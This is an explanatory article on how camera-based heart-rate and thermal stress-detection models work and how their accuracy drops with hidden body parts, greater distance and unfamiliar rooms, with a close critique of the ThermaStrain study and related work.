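# How camera-based stress and vital-sign models lose accuracy with hidden body parts, new distances and new rooms

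## What do these models read from a video?

Camera-based stress and vital-sign models are computer programs that estimate a person's heart rate, stress or emotion from video. They need no electrodes or wristband, which matters most where skin contact does harm. For example, contact sensors can damage the skin of premature babies (Kumar, Veeraraghavan and Sabharval, *DistancePPG*, 2015). Other uses include video consultations with a doctor and monitoring drivers.

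Developers mostly train these models on volunteers who sit or stand in full view, at a set distance, in one laboratory. In real use, a hand may cover a cheek, the person may sit across the room, or the lamp may be in a different place. In *CanonicalPhys*, Wei, Seyedian and colleagues (2026) describe current pulse networks as accurate to within one beat per minute (bpm) on still faces that look into the lens, but far less accurate once the head turns. How much accuracy a model loses depends heavily on what it reads from the video, which may be skin colour, skin temperature, or face and body movement.

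### Colour, heat and behaviour

Each heartbeat pushes a little extra blood into the skin. Haemoglobin, the pigment in blood, absorbs green light strongly, so the face darkens slightly with every beat and recovers in between. Remote photoplethysmography (rPPG) estimates the pulse from these colour changes, usually with an ordinary colour camera. The changes are too small for the eye to see. Kumar and colleagues note that the skin's vessels hold only 2 to 5 per cent of the body's blood, and that this volume changes by only about 5 per cent with the pulse. Even when they averaged over a whole face, the signal moved by no more than one step up or down on the camera's brightness scale. Saiko (2023), in *Physiological Imaging*, estimates the pulse signal at roughly 1 per cent of the skin's average brightness.

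Thermal cameras record the heat a body gives off, and software infers skin temperature from it. Under stress, the sympathetic nervous system, which prepares the body for fight or flight, narrows the blood vessels in the nose, and the nose cools. In *The nose knows*, Theroude, Paisley and colleagues (2026) filmed 29 adults who gave a speech to a panel and did mental arithmetic. Nose temperature fell by an average of 3.30 °C during the speech and 2.52 °C during the arithmetic, measured from the highest resting reading to the lowest reading during the task. Comparing average temperatures would give a smaller drop. This signal is large compared with the pulse, but slow. Among the 16 people whose nose temperature the team measured every second throughout, the lowest point came about two and a half minutes into a task. *Autonomic Regulation of Facial Temperature during Stress* links another change,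 cooling of the upper lip, to sweating.

A thermal camera also picks up heat unrelated to the person's state. In *Reading Between the Heat*, Xiao, Sharma and colleagues (2023) write the energy that reaches the sensor as the sum of what the body emits, what it reflects from its surroundings, and a term for the air in between. Calibration must correct for the last two. Theroude and colleagues compared nose readings with room temperature and found that a warm room also warms the nose itself.

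The remaining source is behaviour, meaning movements of the facial muscles, head and body. Valergaki, Nicodemou and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Facial Videos and Biosignals for Stress Estimation During Driving*, used infrared face videos from a driving simulator. Their software fitted a three-dimensional face to every frame and reduced it to 56 numbers, 50 for expression and 6 for the pose of head and jaw. They compared people's normal drives with drives in which the same people had to text. After smoothing, 38 of the 56 numbers differed reliably in both texting phases, mainly in how fast the face moved, with only weak effects on average positions. A classifier given only the face data labelled about 84 per cent of the nine-second windows correctly. Other systems count eye events, mouth activity and head motion, according to *Multimodal Stress Detection Using Facial Landmarks and Biometric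 Signals* (2023), and a few add posture. People can deliberately mask or suppress their expressions, a weakness that pulse and temperature mostly lack.

So the same obstacle impairs different models in different ways. A surgical mask covers the nose and mouth, hiding the best-studied thermal cue and much of the facial expression, but leaves the forehead visible for estimating pulse.

### From a filmed person to a number

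Most systems process video in a series of steps. *Evaluation of Remote Photoplethysmography Measurement Conditions toward Telemedicine Applications* (Tohma, Nishikawa and colleagues, 2021) describes a complete series for measuring the pulse. The software finds the face and locates facial landmarks, points such as the corners of the eyes and mouth. It uses these to remove the eyes and mouth, then sorts the remaining pixels by colour to exclude hair and beard. The skin that remains is the region of interest, which provides the signal. The software averages the colour of this region in every frame, turns the three colour traces into one pulse trace, and keeps only frequencies between 0.7 and 2.5 cycles per second (42 to 150 bpm). Finally, it finds the peaks and measures the time between successive beats.

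Each step uses only the output of the step before it. If the software finds no face, it gives no answer. Kumar and colleagues report that earlier researchers, who ran a face detector on each frame, kept losing faces that moved. A partly wrong detection is worse, because the software still gives an answer. Xiao and colleagues had a network outline the body in thermal video and set everything outside the outline to zero. The area shared by the network's outline and one drawn by hand was 85 per cent of the total area the two covered. The rest was wall that the program treated as skin, or skin that it discarded.

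Landmark errors can also go unnoticed. If one corner of the mouth is hidden, the software may still guess its position, and an error in that guess shifts every region placed from it, perhaps moving the forehead region onto the hair. *Facial Temperature Responses to Ostracism in Women* used landmarks to place eight circular regions on each thermal image, checked the placement by eye, and recorded the temperature as missing where the placement was wrong. An unattended system has nobody to make that check, so it reports the temperature of the hair as that of the forehead. In low-resolution thermal video, a small region such as the inner corner of the eye may also hold too few pixels for software to place it reliably, as *Nostril-Anchored Geometric ROI Projection for Contactless Forehead Skin Temperature Estimation* notes.

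Movement harms the signal even if the face stays in view. In a study by Tohma and colleagues, the error in the intervals between heartbeats was about twice as large when people answered questions aloud as when they sat silently. Only three young men took part, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

Many programs then pick the strongest frequency in the trace and report it as the heart rate. This fails in dim light because camera noise spreads over the whole range from 0.5 to 4.5 cycles per second. *Weighted Combination and Singular Spectrum Analysis Based Remote Photoplethysmography Pulse Extraction* (2025) compares recordings from 100 lux (a dim room) down to 1 lux and shows the pulse peak becoming harder to distinguish from that noise. A program without a quality check still reports the tallest peak, even if it comes from noise.

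Short recordings are also less accurate. Finotti, Di Lernia and Tsakiris (2026), in *Validation of web-based remote photoplethysmography for heart rate measurement*, compared webcam estimates from 18 people with an electrocardiogram (ECG), which records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. The average error was 3.40 bpm in ten-second clips and 0.81 bpm in 100-second clips. Much of the difference arises because one miscounted beat changes the estimate by 6 bpm in a ten-second clip but by only 0.6 bpm in a 100-second clip.

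A stress model also needs a classifier to label a stretch of the signal "stressed" or "calm". Xiao and colleagues give theirs five seconds of thermal video (25 frames) at a time. Others use heart rate variability, the variation in the time between beats. Detecting a few beats at the wrong time may distort this measure, even when it barely changes the average heart rate.

### Glare, blood and the POS method

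A pixel aimed at a cheek collects light that has taken one of two routes. A large part bounces straight off the surface. This is glare; it has the colour of the lamp and contains no pulse. The rest enters the skin, scatters among tissue and vessels, and comes out again with some of its green missing. Only this diffuse part carries the pulse. Kumar and colleagues write recorded brightness as illumination times reflectance; with the two routes separated and camera noise added, the model is

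$$V(t) = I(t)\,[\,s(t) + d(t)\,] + n(t)$$

where $I$ is the light that falls on the skin, $s$ the surface reflection, $d$ the diffuse reflection and $n$ the noise. A heartbeat changes only $d$, and by very little. Everything else can change by more. If the person leans towards a window, $I$ rises. If the head tilts slightly, $s$ can jump, because glare depends sharply on the angles between lamp, skin and lens. The diffuse part depends on angle too. In the version that Wei and colleagues use, it shrinks with the cosine of the angle between the camera's axis and the direction in which the skin faces, while glare peaks at grazing angles. A patch turned 60 degrees away would then send back half the pulse light, with more glare on top.

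A heartbeat, a brighter lamp and a patch of glare each tint the picture differently, so a method can partly separate them by comparing three colour channels, but not from one channel alone. The POS method (short for "plane orthogonal to skin") uses these differences as follows.

1. Average the red, green and blue values over the chosen skin in each frame.
2. Take a window of 1.6 seconds, 48 frames at 30 frames per second, and divide each colour by its own mean over that window. All three values now hover around 1, and a change of 0.01 means one per cent.
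3. Combine the three colours with the weights (0, 1, −1) and again with (−2, 1, 1). This gives two traces, $S_1 = G - B$ and $S_2 = -2R + G + B$.
4. Rescale the second trace until its spread (its standard deviation, $\sigma$) matches that of the first, and add them: $h = S_1 + \frac{\sigma(S_1)}{\sigma(S_2)}\,S_2$.
5. Move the window along by one frame, repeat, and add the overlapping pieces into one continuous pulse trace.

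Each set of weights sums to zero, so changes in the lamp's brightness cancel out. If the light brightens by 5 per cent, all three normalised colours rise by 0.05, and $S_1$ and $S_2$ do not change.

Removing glare requires the fourth step. In an invented example, the skin averages 200 in red, 150 in green and 120 in blue, and white glare adds 3 to each. After normalisation the increases are 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so $S_1$ changes by −0.005 and $S_2$ by +0.015, in opposite directions. A heartbeat that lowers normalised red by 0.002, green by 0.010 and blue by 0.005 changes $S_1$ by −0.005 and $S_2$ by −0.011, in the same direction. If glare dominates the window, the fourth step multiplies $S_2$ by about one third to match the spread of $S_1$, then adds the two. The glare cancels (−0.005 + 0.005), while the heartbeat leaves a change of nearly 0.009 in magnitude.

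The trick works only if the glare is close to white and the patch remains the same piece of skin throughout the window. Wei and colleagues stress the second condition because it fails when the head turns. CHROM, an older method related to POS, also mixes the colour channels to remove glare, but it assumes a standard skin colour to correct for the tint of the light.

Neural networks replace these hand-written steps with operations they learn from examples. Some take in the face video directly, others take in a map that stacks the colour traces of many facial regions, and both output a pulse wave. According to *PhysNeXt* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), raw video keeps the finest detail along with all the noise from movement and lighting, while the map is compact but loses some of the detail. Wei and colleagues still use the old formula, POS, by training their network partly to reproduce its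 output for the forehead.

### Why more skin gives a cleaner pulse

These models have to average pixels over a patch to find a pulse. Kumar and colleagues saw variations in a single forehead pixel that had no relation to the heartbeat.

Suppose the pulse moves every pixel by 0.5 brightness steps, and random noise in each pixel has a spread of 5 steps. The signal-to-noise ratio of one pixel is then 0.1, which is hopeless. Average 100 pixels and the pulse is still 0.5, since all of them darken together. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel, so it partly cancels. The variances of independent noises add up, which makes the variance of the average $\sigma^2/N$ and its spread $\sigma/\sqrt{N}$. With 100 pixels the noise falls to 0.5 and the ratio rises to 1. With 10,000 pixels, a square of 100 by 100, it reaches 10. In general

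$$\text{SNR}_N = \sqrt{N}\;\text{SNR}_1 .$$

Saiko arrives at the same rule by counting photons. Measuring a 1 per cent change with a signal ten times the noise takes about a million photons, but a camera pixel may fill up at 10,000 to 20,000. A block of ten by ten pixels can collect a million photons with 10,000 in each pixel.

The ratio is proportional to the square root of the number of visible pixels, so the first pixels lost reduce it least. Hiding half of the 10,000 pixels in the example lowers the ratio from 10 to 7.1, and hiding three quarters lowers it to 5. A face farther from the camera covers fewer pixels, which lowers the ratio in the same way.

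Real faces give worse results than the formula predicts, for two reasons. First, pixels often share the same noise. When the head tilts, glare changes across a whole cheek at once, so averaging over that cheek doesn't remove it. Second, skin differs from place to place. Kumar and colleagues compared three small patches on one face and got pulses of different quality, because light and blood supply vary over the face. Giving the better regions more weight improved the signal-to-noise ratio by 4.1 decibels on average, about as much as using 2.6 times as many equally good pixels would, and by 6 to 7 decibels for people with darker skin. *Optimising rPPG Signal Extraction by Exploiting Facial Surface Orientation* (2022) describes other methods that update their choice of regions as the head moves, some of them based on the strength of the pulse in each region. A hand over the best patch can therefore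 weaken the signal far more than the size of the covered area would suggest.

### Who decides that someone is stressed?

Researchers can check a model's heart-rate estimate against a direct measurement. Finotti and colleagues, for example, attached electrodes to each volunteer and counted the beats. No instrument measures stress directly, so researchers use one of three substitutes.

Stress labels most commonly come from the assigned task, so anyone doing the hard task counts as stressed. Xiao and colleagues labelled four tasks as stress and two as calm, and also asked people to rate their stress from 0 to 5. The calm tasks averaged 0.73 (watching a calm video) and 0.83 (slow counting). The stress tasks averaged 1.42 (preparing to sing), 1.8 (recalling a bad memory), 2.99 (watching disturbing film clips) and 3.33 (counting backwards by 17). Preparing to sing was therefore rated much closer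 to slow counting than to counting backwards by 17, but it was still labelled as stress. The calm tasks also always came first, to keep leftover stress out of them. As a result, anything that drifts over a 15-minute session, including skin temperature, could help a model tell the two classes apart.

Valergaki and colleagues also labelled by task phase, counting a window as stressed if more than 40 per cent of its frames fell in a stress phase. Texting at the wheel is stressful, but it also moves the eyes and head, whatever the driver feels. Head pose was among the strongest cues they found, so some of what their model detects may be texting rather than stress.

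People's questionnaire answers do not always match their physical responses. In the study by Theroude and colleagues, the speech cooled the nose more than the arithmetic did, even in people who found the arithmetic more stressful. A survey of stress over the past month showed no relation to nose temperature, perhaps because the nose's reaction lasts only minutes. Ratings of bodily anxiety at the worst moment of the session did correlate with the temperature drop in the speech task, at 0.47.

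The last substitute is a wearable sensor. Xiao and colleagues report that electrodermal activity (EDA), the change in the skin's electrical conductance caused by sweating, responds within one to three seconds of a stressful event, while skin temperature takes four to five. They used EDA to help train their thermal model and a wristband's pulse signal to check the labels. One measure of heart rate variability rose across the stress tasks as a group. This supports labeling the tasks as stressful overall, but it is little evidence that a given person was stressed in a given five seconds. Sensors of this kind measure arousal, which excitement can cause as well as stress.

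An error of 5 bpm therefore means that the camera-based estimate was off by 5 bpm, whereas an error in a test of a stress model may come from either the model or the label.

### Scores, and what happens on new data

The usual score for heart rate is the mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the error in beats per minute (bpm), regardless of its direction. If three clips have true rates of 70, 80 and 90 bpm and the estimates are 72, 79 and 99, the errors are 2, 1 and 9 and the MAE is 4 bpm, mostly because of the third clip.

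Stress classifiers need other scores. For example, in 100 windows of video, 40 stressed and 60 calm, a model might label 32 of the stressed windows and 15 of the calm ones "stressed".

| Score | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | share of stressed cases called stressed | 32 of 40 = 80% |
| Specificity | share of calm cases called calm | 45 of 60 = 75% |
| Precision | share of "stressed" calls that are right | 32 of 47 = 68% |
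| F1 score | 2 × precision × sensitivity ÷ (precision + sensitivity) | 0.74 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and does not count the calm windows that the model got right. It also depends on the proportion of stressed and calm windows. In a test with equal numbers of each, a program that always answered "stressed" would score 0.67, so the baseline for that test is 0.67. *Multimodal Stress Detection Using Facial Landmarks and Biometric Signals* cites a thermal stress study with a sensitivity of 77 per cent and a specificity of 78 per cent. A system with those rates misses 23 of every 100 stressed cases and raises a false alarm in 22 of every 100 calm ones.

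All these scores describe a model's performance on particular data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on, such as different people, lamps, cameras or distances. Valergaki and colleagues and Xiao and colleagues both used a person-disjoint split, in which nobody appears in both the training and test data. This tests a model on new people, but in the same laboratory. A cross-dataset test goes further by training a model on one dataset and testing it on another without further training.

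Such tests of pulse models often use three public datasets that pair face videos with pulse readings from a contact sensor. UBFC-rPPG is a common training set with comparatively little variation in head pose. PURE has more head movement. MMPD includes a range of skin tones and kinds of motion, and is the hardest of the four datasets that Wei and colleagues used.

The best models make very small errors when they are trained and tested on the same dataset. *PHASE-Net* (2025) reports an MAE of 0.14 bpm on PURE and 0.15 on UBFC-rPPG. Errors can be much larger when the test videos come from a different dataset. *Exploring Remote Physiological Signal Measurement under Dynamic Lighting Conditions at Night* (2025) trained three networks on older datasets and tested them on new night-time recordings. The best combination of network and training set, which used UBFC-rPPG, had an MAE of 3.9 bpm under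 the simplest lighting. Networks trained on COHFACE, another public dataset, failed almost completely.

The networks and test videos differ, so unfamiliar data may not account for the whole gap between 0.14 and 3.9. Some datasets are hard even for a model trained on them. The *PHASE-Net* network had an MAE of 5.89 bpm on BUAA-MIHR, a dataset with large changes in lighting, even though it was trained on videos from the same dataset.

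## What did a thermal stress detector lose when body parts, distance and room changed?

Xiao and colleagues tested ThermaStrain, their stress model for thermal video, on people at three distances from the camera, on bodies with parts blanked out, and on one man at a desk in an unfamiliar setting. It labelled about 91 per cent of windows correctly at 5 to 7 feet and about 73 per cent at 9 to 11 feet. With two body sections hidden, it labelled about 72 per cent correctly. Its accuracy in the desk trial was about 85 per cent, but this is weak evidence because all the stressed video was recorded on one day and all the calm video on the next.

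### Thirty-two students at three distances

The volunteers were 32 students aged 22 to 32, 20 women and 12 men. Each stood in front of a screen and a thermal camera that took five frames a second at 240 by 320 pixels. The team marked lines on the floor 5, 7 and 9 feet (1.5, 2.1 and 2.7 metres) from the camera and assigned each person to one at random. Ten people used the nearest line, twelve the middle one and ten the farthest. They were asked to stay within a foot or two behind their line, so the farthest people stood up to 11 feet (3.4 metres) from the camera. Because each person used only one line, any comparison between distances also compares different people.

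Everyone did the two calm tasks first and then the four stress tasks (watching film clips, preparing a song, counting backward and recalling a bad memory), while a wristband recorded EDA.

### Training with a wristband, working without one

EDA is a better guide to these stress labels than thermal video is, but it needs a sensor on the skin. Xiao and colleagues therefore used EDA only during training, a method they call co-teaching. Their reasoning is that sweat lowers the temperature that a thermal camera registers, so the video should contain a faint trace of the EDA signal, and a network could learn to find it. Training works like this:

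1. A network turns the 25 frames of a five-second window into a list of numbers, $z_t$. One part of it processes each frame, and another combines the frames over time.
2. A much smaller network takes six summary figures of the EDA from the same five seconds, such as the mean and the spread, and turns them into a list of the same length, $z_e$.
3. A single classifier takes each list separately. It gives one probability of stress from the video and another from the EDA.
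4. Training adjusts all three networks to make this total as small as possible:

$$L = \ell_t + \ell_e + \alpha\,\ell_s + \beta\,\ell_c$$

Here $\ell_t$ and $\ell_e$ are penalties for wrong answers from the video and from the EDA, $\ell_s$ is the mean squared difference between the two lists, and $\ell_c$ is a penalty for disagreement between the two probabilities. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight $\ell_s$ and $\ell_c$.

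In an invented example, the EDA gives a 90 per cent probability of stress for a window from a stressed person, while the video gives only 60 per cent. The video's penalty for error is $-\ln 0.6$, or 0.51. The disagreement adds $0.6 \ln(0.6/0.9) + 0.4 \ln(0.4/0.1)$, or 0.31, before weighting. Moving the video's prediction towards 90 per cent lowers both penalties.

After training, the model works from thermal video alone, without the EDA network. The thermal baseline in the table below uses a similar video network but was trained without EDA.

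| Model | Signal needed in use | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermal baseline | video | 84% | 67% | 76.2% |
| ThermaStrain | video | 89% | 76% | 83.17% |
| EDA baseline | wristband | 86% | 86% | 85.71% |
| Combined model | video and wristband | 92% | 85% | 89.13% |

Co-teaching raised accuracy by 7 percentage points. (Xiao and colleagues report "over 9%", which is the relative gain.) This closed most of the accuracy gap with the wristband, but specificity was still 10 points lower than the wristband's, so false alarms were the model's main weakness even before body parts, distance or room changed.

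The 83 per cent is probably a little high. The team split the volunteers five times into a training group and a validation group, with no one in both. They describe no third group, so they apparently chose the model's settings on the same people whose results they reported. Small design choices had a large effect on accuracy, which fell to 77.64 per cent without the disagreement penalty and to 79.17 per cent with a different measure of similarity between the two lists. Picking the best of several variants on a few dozen people tends to favour one that happens to suit those people. The baselines went through the same kind of search, so the comparison between models is more reliable than the 83 per cent itself.

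It is also uncertain how much of the EDA signal a thermal camera can pick up. Xiao and colleagues cite earlier work that found correlations of 0.94 and 0.96 between skin conductance and thermal signals from the finger and the area around the nose. A more recent study, *Thermal Imaging for Contactless Cardiorespiratory and Sudomotor Response Monitoring* (Álvarez Casado, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), found much weaker correlations when it compared thermal face video with EDA from the palm in 31 recordings of eight people in a driving simulator. The best fixed combination of face region and filter reached an average absolute correlation of 0.40, a measure on which even two unrelated slow signals would score above zero. Some single recordings reached 0.89. The camera was about 1.2 metres from the face and had a higher resolution than ThermaStrain's, so conditions were, if anything, easier.

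This doesn't refute co-teaching, because ThermaStrain's camera can also film the hands, and a classifier can benefit from EDA without reproducing the whole trace. But the extra penalties may help simply by stabilising a large network trained on data from few people. The team also tried an electrocardiogram and heart rate as the guiding signal, and EDA worked better than either, which gives some support to the sweat explanation.

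### Farther away, calm people looked stressed

Xiao and colleagues broke ThermaStrain's results down by distance for 22 of the 32 sessions. They do not explain why the other ten are missing.

| Distance | Sessions | Sensitivity | Specificity | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5–7 feet | 7 | 93% | 89% | 91.36% |
| 7–9 feet | 8 | 82% | 90% | 87.81% |
| 9–11 feet | 7 | 88% | 52% | 72.58% |

Accuracy dropped by less than 4 points from the near group to the middle group, then by 15 points from the middle group to the far group (9 to 11 feet). Almost all of the second drop came from errors on calm windows. Specificity fell to 52 per cent in the far group, so the model labelled nearly half of the calm windows "stressed". Sensitivity was 88 per cent, higher than in the middle group. The calm tasks took everyone about four minutes, so each person may have contributed a similar number of calm windows.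 If so, the seven people in the far group produced about two thirds of all the false alarms in the table.

In daily use the model would perform worse than 73 per cent accuracy suggests, because most people are calm most of the time. If people were stressed in 100 of 1,000 windows, the model at 9 to 11 feet would detect 88 of those and raise about 433 false alarms, so only one alarm in six would be right. At 5 to 7 feet it would detect 93 and raise about 99 false alarms, so nearly half of the alarms would be right.

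Xiao and colleagues blame the loss on weaker heat readings in each pixel and fewer pixels on the important parts of the body. Both would leave the model with less information, but neither explains why the errors went so strongly in one direction. The way the team prepared the video may be part of the reason. They set everything outside the body to zero and then rescaled each window by its mean and standard deviation. If the rescaling included the blank background, as the order of the steps suggests, the size of the body in the picture changes the numbers that stand for its temperature. For a body of even temperature that fills a fraction $p$ of the frame, the rescaled value is

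$$\sqrt{\frac{1-p}{p}}$$

whatever the temperature is. A body that fills 40 per cent of the frame gets a value of 1.2, and one that fills 20 per cent gets 2.0. The network could learn to allow for this, but at most ten of the people it learned from stood at the far line.

A model of this kind scores each window and labels it "stressed" if the score passes a cut-off. Xiao and colleagues report results for only one cut-off, so their results don't show how distance affected the scores. Distance may have raised all of them, in which case a separate cut-off for distant people would recover much of the lost accuracy, or it may have made calm and stressed windows score alike, in which case no cut-off would help.

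The larger problem with the table is that each row contains different people. Deb, Sharma and Salekin (2026) show how much that can matter in *Representation Is Not Enough*, a study from the same laboratory. They followed a similar procedure with 67 people, 25 of whom had opioid use disorder, an addiction to drugs such as heroin or prescription painkillers. They trained a new thermal model on people from both groups and applied one cut-off to everyone. When tested on people not used in training, the model had a sensitivity of 93 per cent and a specificity of 91 per cent for the eight without the disorder, and 86 and 50 per cent for the six with it. This is almost exactly the pattern in ThermaStrain's far group, although the new study did not compare distances.

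Deb and colleagues also estimated how much these figures depend on who was tested. The 95 per cent interval for specificity ran from 80 to 99 per cent in the group of eight and from 28 to 70 per cent in the group of six. ThermaStrain's figures, which come from groups of seven or eight, must be about as uncertain. Distance is still the most likely cause of the fall from 90 to 52 per cent, since the team assigned the lines at random and all the volunteers were young students. But the true loss could be much smaller or larger than 38 points. Filming the same people at all three lines would have given a far better estimate.

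The training data included volunteers at all three distances, so the table shows how accurate the model is at distances it was trained on. Accuracy could drop further at a distance missing from the training data.

### Blanking out parts of the body

In a shared room, furniture and other people often hide part of a person, so Xiao and colleagues retrained the model on video with synthetic occlusion. A program divided each body into eight sections: the left and right halves of the head and of the trunk, both upper arms and both lower arms. During training, they set one section to zero in 23 per cent of cases, two in 23 per cent and three in 24 per cent, and left the body whole in the other 30 per cent. They trained the baselines the same way and then hid chosen sections in the test videos.

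One of these baselines, the hallucination model, also uses EDA during training. It learns to generate an imitation EDA list from the video, then classifies it together with the video's own list. The table gives the accuracy of three of the five models.

| Hidden section | ThermaStrain | Thermal baseline | Hallucination model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 75% | 77% |
| Left head | 79% | 75% | 76% |
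| Right head | 75% | 73% | **77%** |
| Left trunk | 73% | 73% | **74%** |
| Right trunk | 72% | 68% | **73%** |
| Left upper arm | 79% | 75% | 76% |
| Right upper arm | 78% | 71% | 76% |
| Left lower arm | 80% | 75% | 77% |
| Right lower arm | 79% | 75% | 77% |

Training with hidden body parts lowered ThermaStrain's accuracy on whole bodies by about 2 points, from 83 to 81 per cent. From there, hiding one arm section lowered accuracy by at most 3 points, while hiding half the trunk lowered it by 8 or 9. With any two sections hidden, accuracy averaged about 72 per cent, compared with 68 for the thermal baseline and 69.7 for the hallucination model.

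The hallucination model beat ThermaStrain when the right half of the head or either half of the trunk was hidden, and the plain thermal baseline matched ThermaStrain when the left half of the trunk was hidden. These figures, reported by Xiao and colleagues, contradict their statement that ThermaStrain consistently outperformed all the baselines in these tests. The hallucination model led by only 1 or 2 points, too little to show that it is better, but ThermaStrain lost its lead in exactly the cases where hiding a body part did the most harm. ThermaStrain also dropped further from its starting level (up to 9 points) than the hallucination model did (up to 4).

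The trunk's large effect is odd, because clothes usually cover the trunk and the best-studied thermal sign of stress is in the nose. Xiao and colleagues also mapped which areas influenced the model's predictions, and the face, neck and hands stood out. But the maps cover three frames from three people, whereas the masking results come from the whole test. The trunk may matter so much because it is the largest section, so blanking half of it changes the picture most. The model may also rely partly on posture, movement or the outline of the body.

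The follow-up study makes the second reason more plausible. Deb and colleagues divided each frame into a grid and stretched the brightness range of every cell separately. This removes the actual temperature, so their model cannot detect when a whole cell warms or cools evenly. The model still separated stressed from calm windows well. The most influential cells were in the lower middle of the frame, not where one would expect the face. In one window that the model wrongly classified as calm, the two most influential cells were at the right-hand edge, next to the blank background. Such a model may work well when the room temperature changes but poorly when a chair alters the visible outline.

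The masking test also differs from real obstruction because the software used a full view of the body to find its outline and divide it into sections, and only then removed some of them. If a desk or another person hid part of the body, the software would have to find the outline from a partial view, and any mistakes would add to the losses in the table. The team filmed three or four people in the room together, and a program picked out the right person 97 per cent of the time, but they did not measure stress in those recordings.

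The results also don't show how much training with hidden body parts helped. Every model in the table was trained this way, and there are no figures for a model tested on hidden parts without that training.

### New stress tasks and a mock workplace

Xiao and colleagues tested unfamiliar situations in two ways. In the milder test, the models were trained with only the film clips and the backward counting as examples of stress, then tested on the song and the bad memory. ThermaStrain's accuracy fell by about 2 points, to 81.36 per cent, and the thermal baseline's fell by 3, to 73.24 per cent.

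This is encouraging, but only the stress tasks were new. The room and the calm tasks stayed the same, and the calm tasks still came first. As the team point out, stress from one task may also have lasted into the next. Another reason for caution is that the EDA baseline did better on the two new tasks, the song and the bad memory (89.34 per cent), than on all four together (85.71 per cent), although people had rated those two the least stressful. Sweating that built up during the session, whatever its cause, could produce this result.

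The team also tested the retrained model in a mock workplace. A man who had not taken part before sat at a desk, about 3 feet from a camera placed at 45 degrees to his left. He spent about an hour on an online programming contest one day and about an hour watching YouTube videos of his choice the next. The team counted all the video from the first day as stressed and all of it from the second as calm. Without further training, the model labelled 84.59 per cent of the video correctly.

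The model reached 84.59 per cent accuracy in the trial, although the camera angle, distance, posture, task and background were all new. In the laboratory, with the whole body visible, it had reached 81 per cent. The similar accuracy is what one would expect if such changes did not affect the model, but other explanations fit the result equally well.

The main difficulty is that each day had its own label, so the model could have told the days apart without detecting stress. The man may have worn a different shirt, sat closer to the camera or been in a warmer room on one of the days. Typing also looks different from watching a screen, whether or not it is stressful. A model that responded only to one of these differences would still tend to give one label on the first day and the other on the second, with an even chance of assigning them correctly. The trial is therefore closer to two observations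 than to the thousands of windows used to calculate the percentage.

The wristband data are inconclusive. Xiao and colleagues calculated a measure of heart rate variability that tends to rise under stress, and it averaged 1.71 on the contest day and 1.57 on the other. Their statistical test put the probability of a difference this large arising by chance at less than one in a million. But each value covers three minutes and starts one second after the previous one, so neighbouring values share 179 of their 180 seconds. A test that treats them as independent greatly overstates the certainty. Even a real difference between the two days could come from sleep, coffee or the time of day. Switching between contest and videos several times within each day would have removed most of these doubts.

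The new distance was also an easy one. Three feet is closer than any distance in training, and ThermaStrain had performed best close to the camera. The trial therefore offers no evidence about how it would perform with a camera on the far wall of an office. Because everything changed at once, the trial also can't show how the new angle alone affected accuracy. The team write that establishing robustness would take many participants, varied scenarios and different indoor settings, and they present the trial only as a sign of potential.

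### Room temperature

Room temperature is a particular concern for thermal models because it affects what they measure. Xiao and colleagues collected their data over two years and in all seasons, with the thermostat set to 68 °F (20 °C) from mid-September to mid-May and to 76 °F (24.4 °C) in summer. They list as a limitation that they did not record the actual temperature in any session, so they could not test how a warmer or cooler room affects accuracy. They also note that all the volunteers were of similar age and that nearly all the data came from a laboratory.

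The two settings differ by 4.4 °C in room temperature. Skin temperature changes less than room temperature does, but the change of season could plausibly shift it enough to matter compared with the effect of stress.

Most of that shift would be real warming or cooling of the skin. Errors in the camera's reading are probably smaller. Skin gives off about 98 per cent as much heat radiation as a perfect emitter and reflects about 2 per cent of the radiation from its surroundings, so walls that become 5 °C warmer add only about 0.1 °C to the reading. Álvarez Casado and colleagues also list air currents and slow drift in the surroundings as sources of error.

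Skin also takes time to adjust after a person enters a room. *Infrared Thermal Imaging (ITI), a Non‐invasive Window Into Early Emotion Regulation* (Nazzari and colleagues, 2025) reviews thermal studies of children and repeats the usual recommendations of a room between 18 and 23 °C, no draughts or direct sunlight, and a 15-minute wait before recording. ThermaStrain's summer setting is above that temperature range. Xiao and colleagues mention time to read and sign a consent form, but no fixed waiting period.

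This makes the fixed order of the tasks a bigger problem. Someone who comes in from a cold street may still be warming up during the calm tasks. A model that relied on that warming couldn't use it in an office where everyone has been sitting for hours. Rescaling each window removes a change that affects the whole body evenly, but not one that affects the nose or hands more than the forehead.

Theroude and colleagues guarded against much of this. Their volunteers waited 15 minutes, and the team measured temperature and humidity and entered both in the camera's settings. They also varied the order of the two stress tasks and added a second calm period at the end. The second calm period is especially useful because slow adjustment to the room would not easily explain a nose that warms up again after the stress ends.

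Another remedy, used by Deb and colleagues, is to subtract each person's own average from the signal, which removes any steady difference between people or rooms. The average comes from up to 24 unlabelled windows, about a minute and a half of video, so the model cannot assess a new person immediately. In their tests, the software drew those windows from the whole session, and about three quarters of them came from stress tasks. An office system would more likely calibrate in the first few minutes, which they did not test.

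Even with this correction, the model did much worse on an unfamiliar group. Deb and colleagues measured how often it scored a randomly chosen stressed window higher than a randomly chosen calm one, where guessing would give 50 per cent. When they trained it on people with and without opioid use disorder, the figure was 94 per cent on unseen people from both groups. When they trained it only on people without the disorder and tested it on people who had it, the figure was 77 per cent. They recorded some sessions in a university building and others in a hospital. They list the site, the room conditions and differences between the people among the possible causes, but their data cannot separate these.

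A cleaner test would be to train a model on recordings from one place and test it on recordings from another. For *StressVision*, Xia, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2023) had two sets of recordings that would have allowed a similar test. They filmed 36 people with one hand in ice-cold or warm water while others walked about in the background, and they had older, similar recordings of 42 people in a controlled laboratory. They combined the two sets for training and testing and reported 87 per cent accuracy. That figure therefore doesn't show how well a model trained on one set would do on the other.

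## How much does a covered face cost a pulse estimate?

In *Evaluation of Video-Based rPPG in Challenging Environments*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) drew a white face mask onto the faces in the UBFC-rPPG videos. This raised the average error of POS by 2 bpm and that of EfficientPhys, a neural network, by 23 bpm. The mask hid the same skin from both methods, so lost skin alone can't explain the difference.

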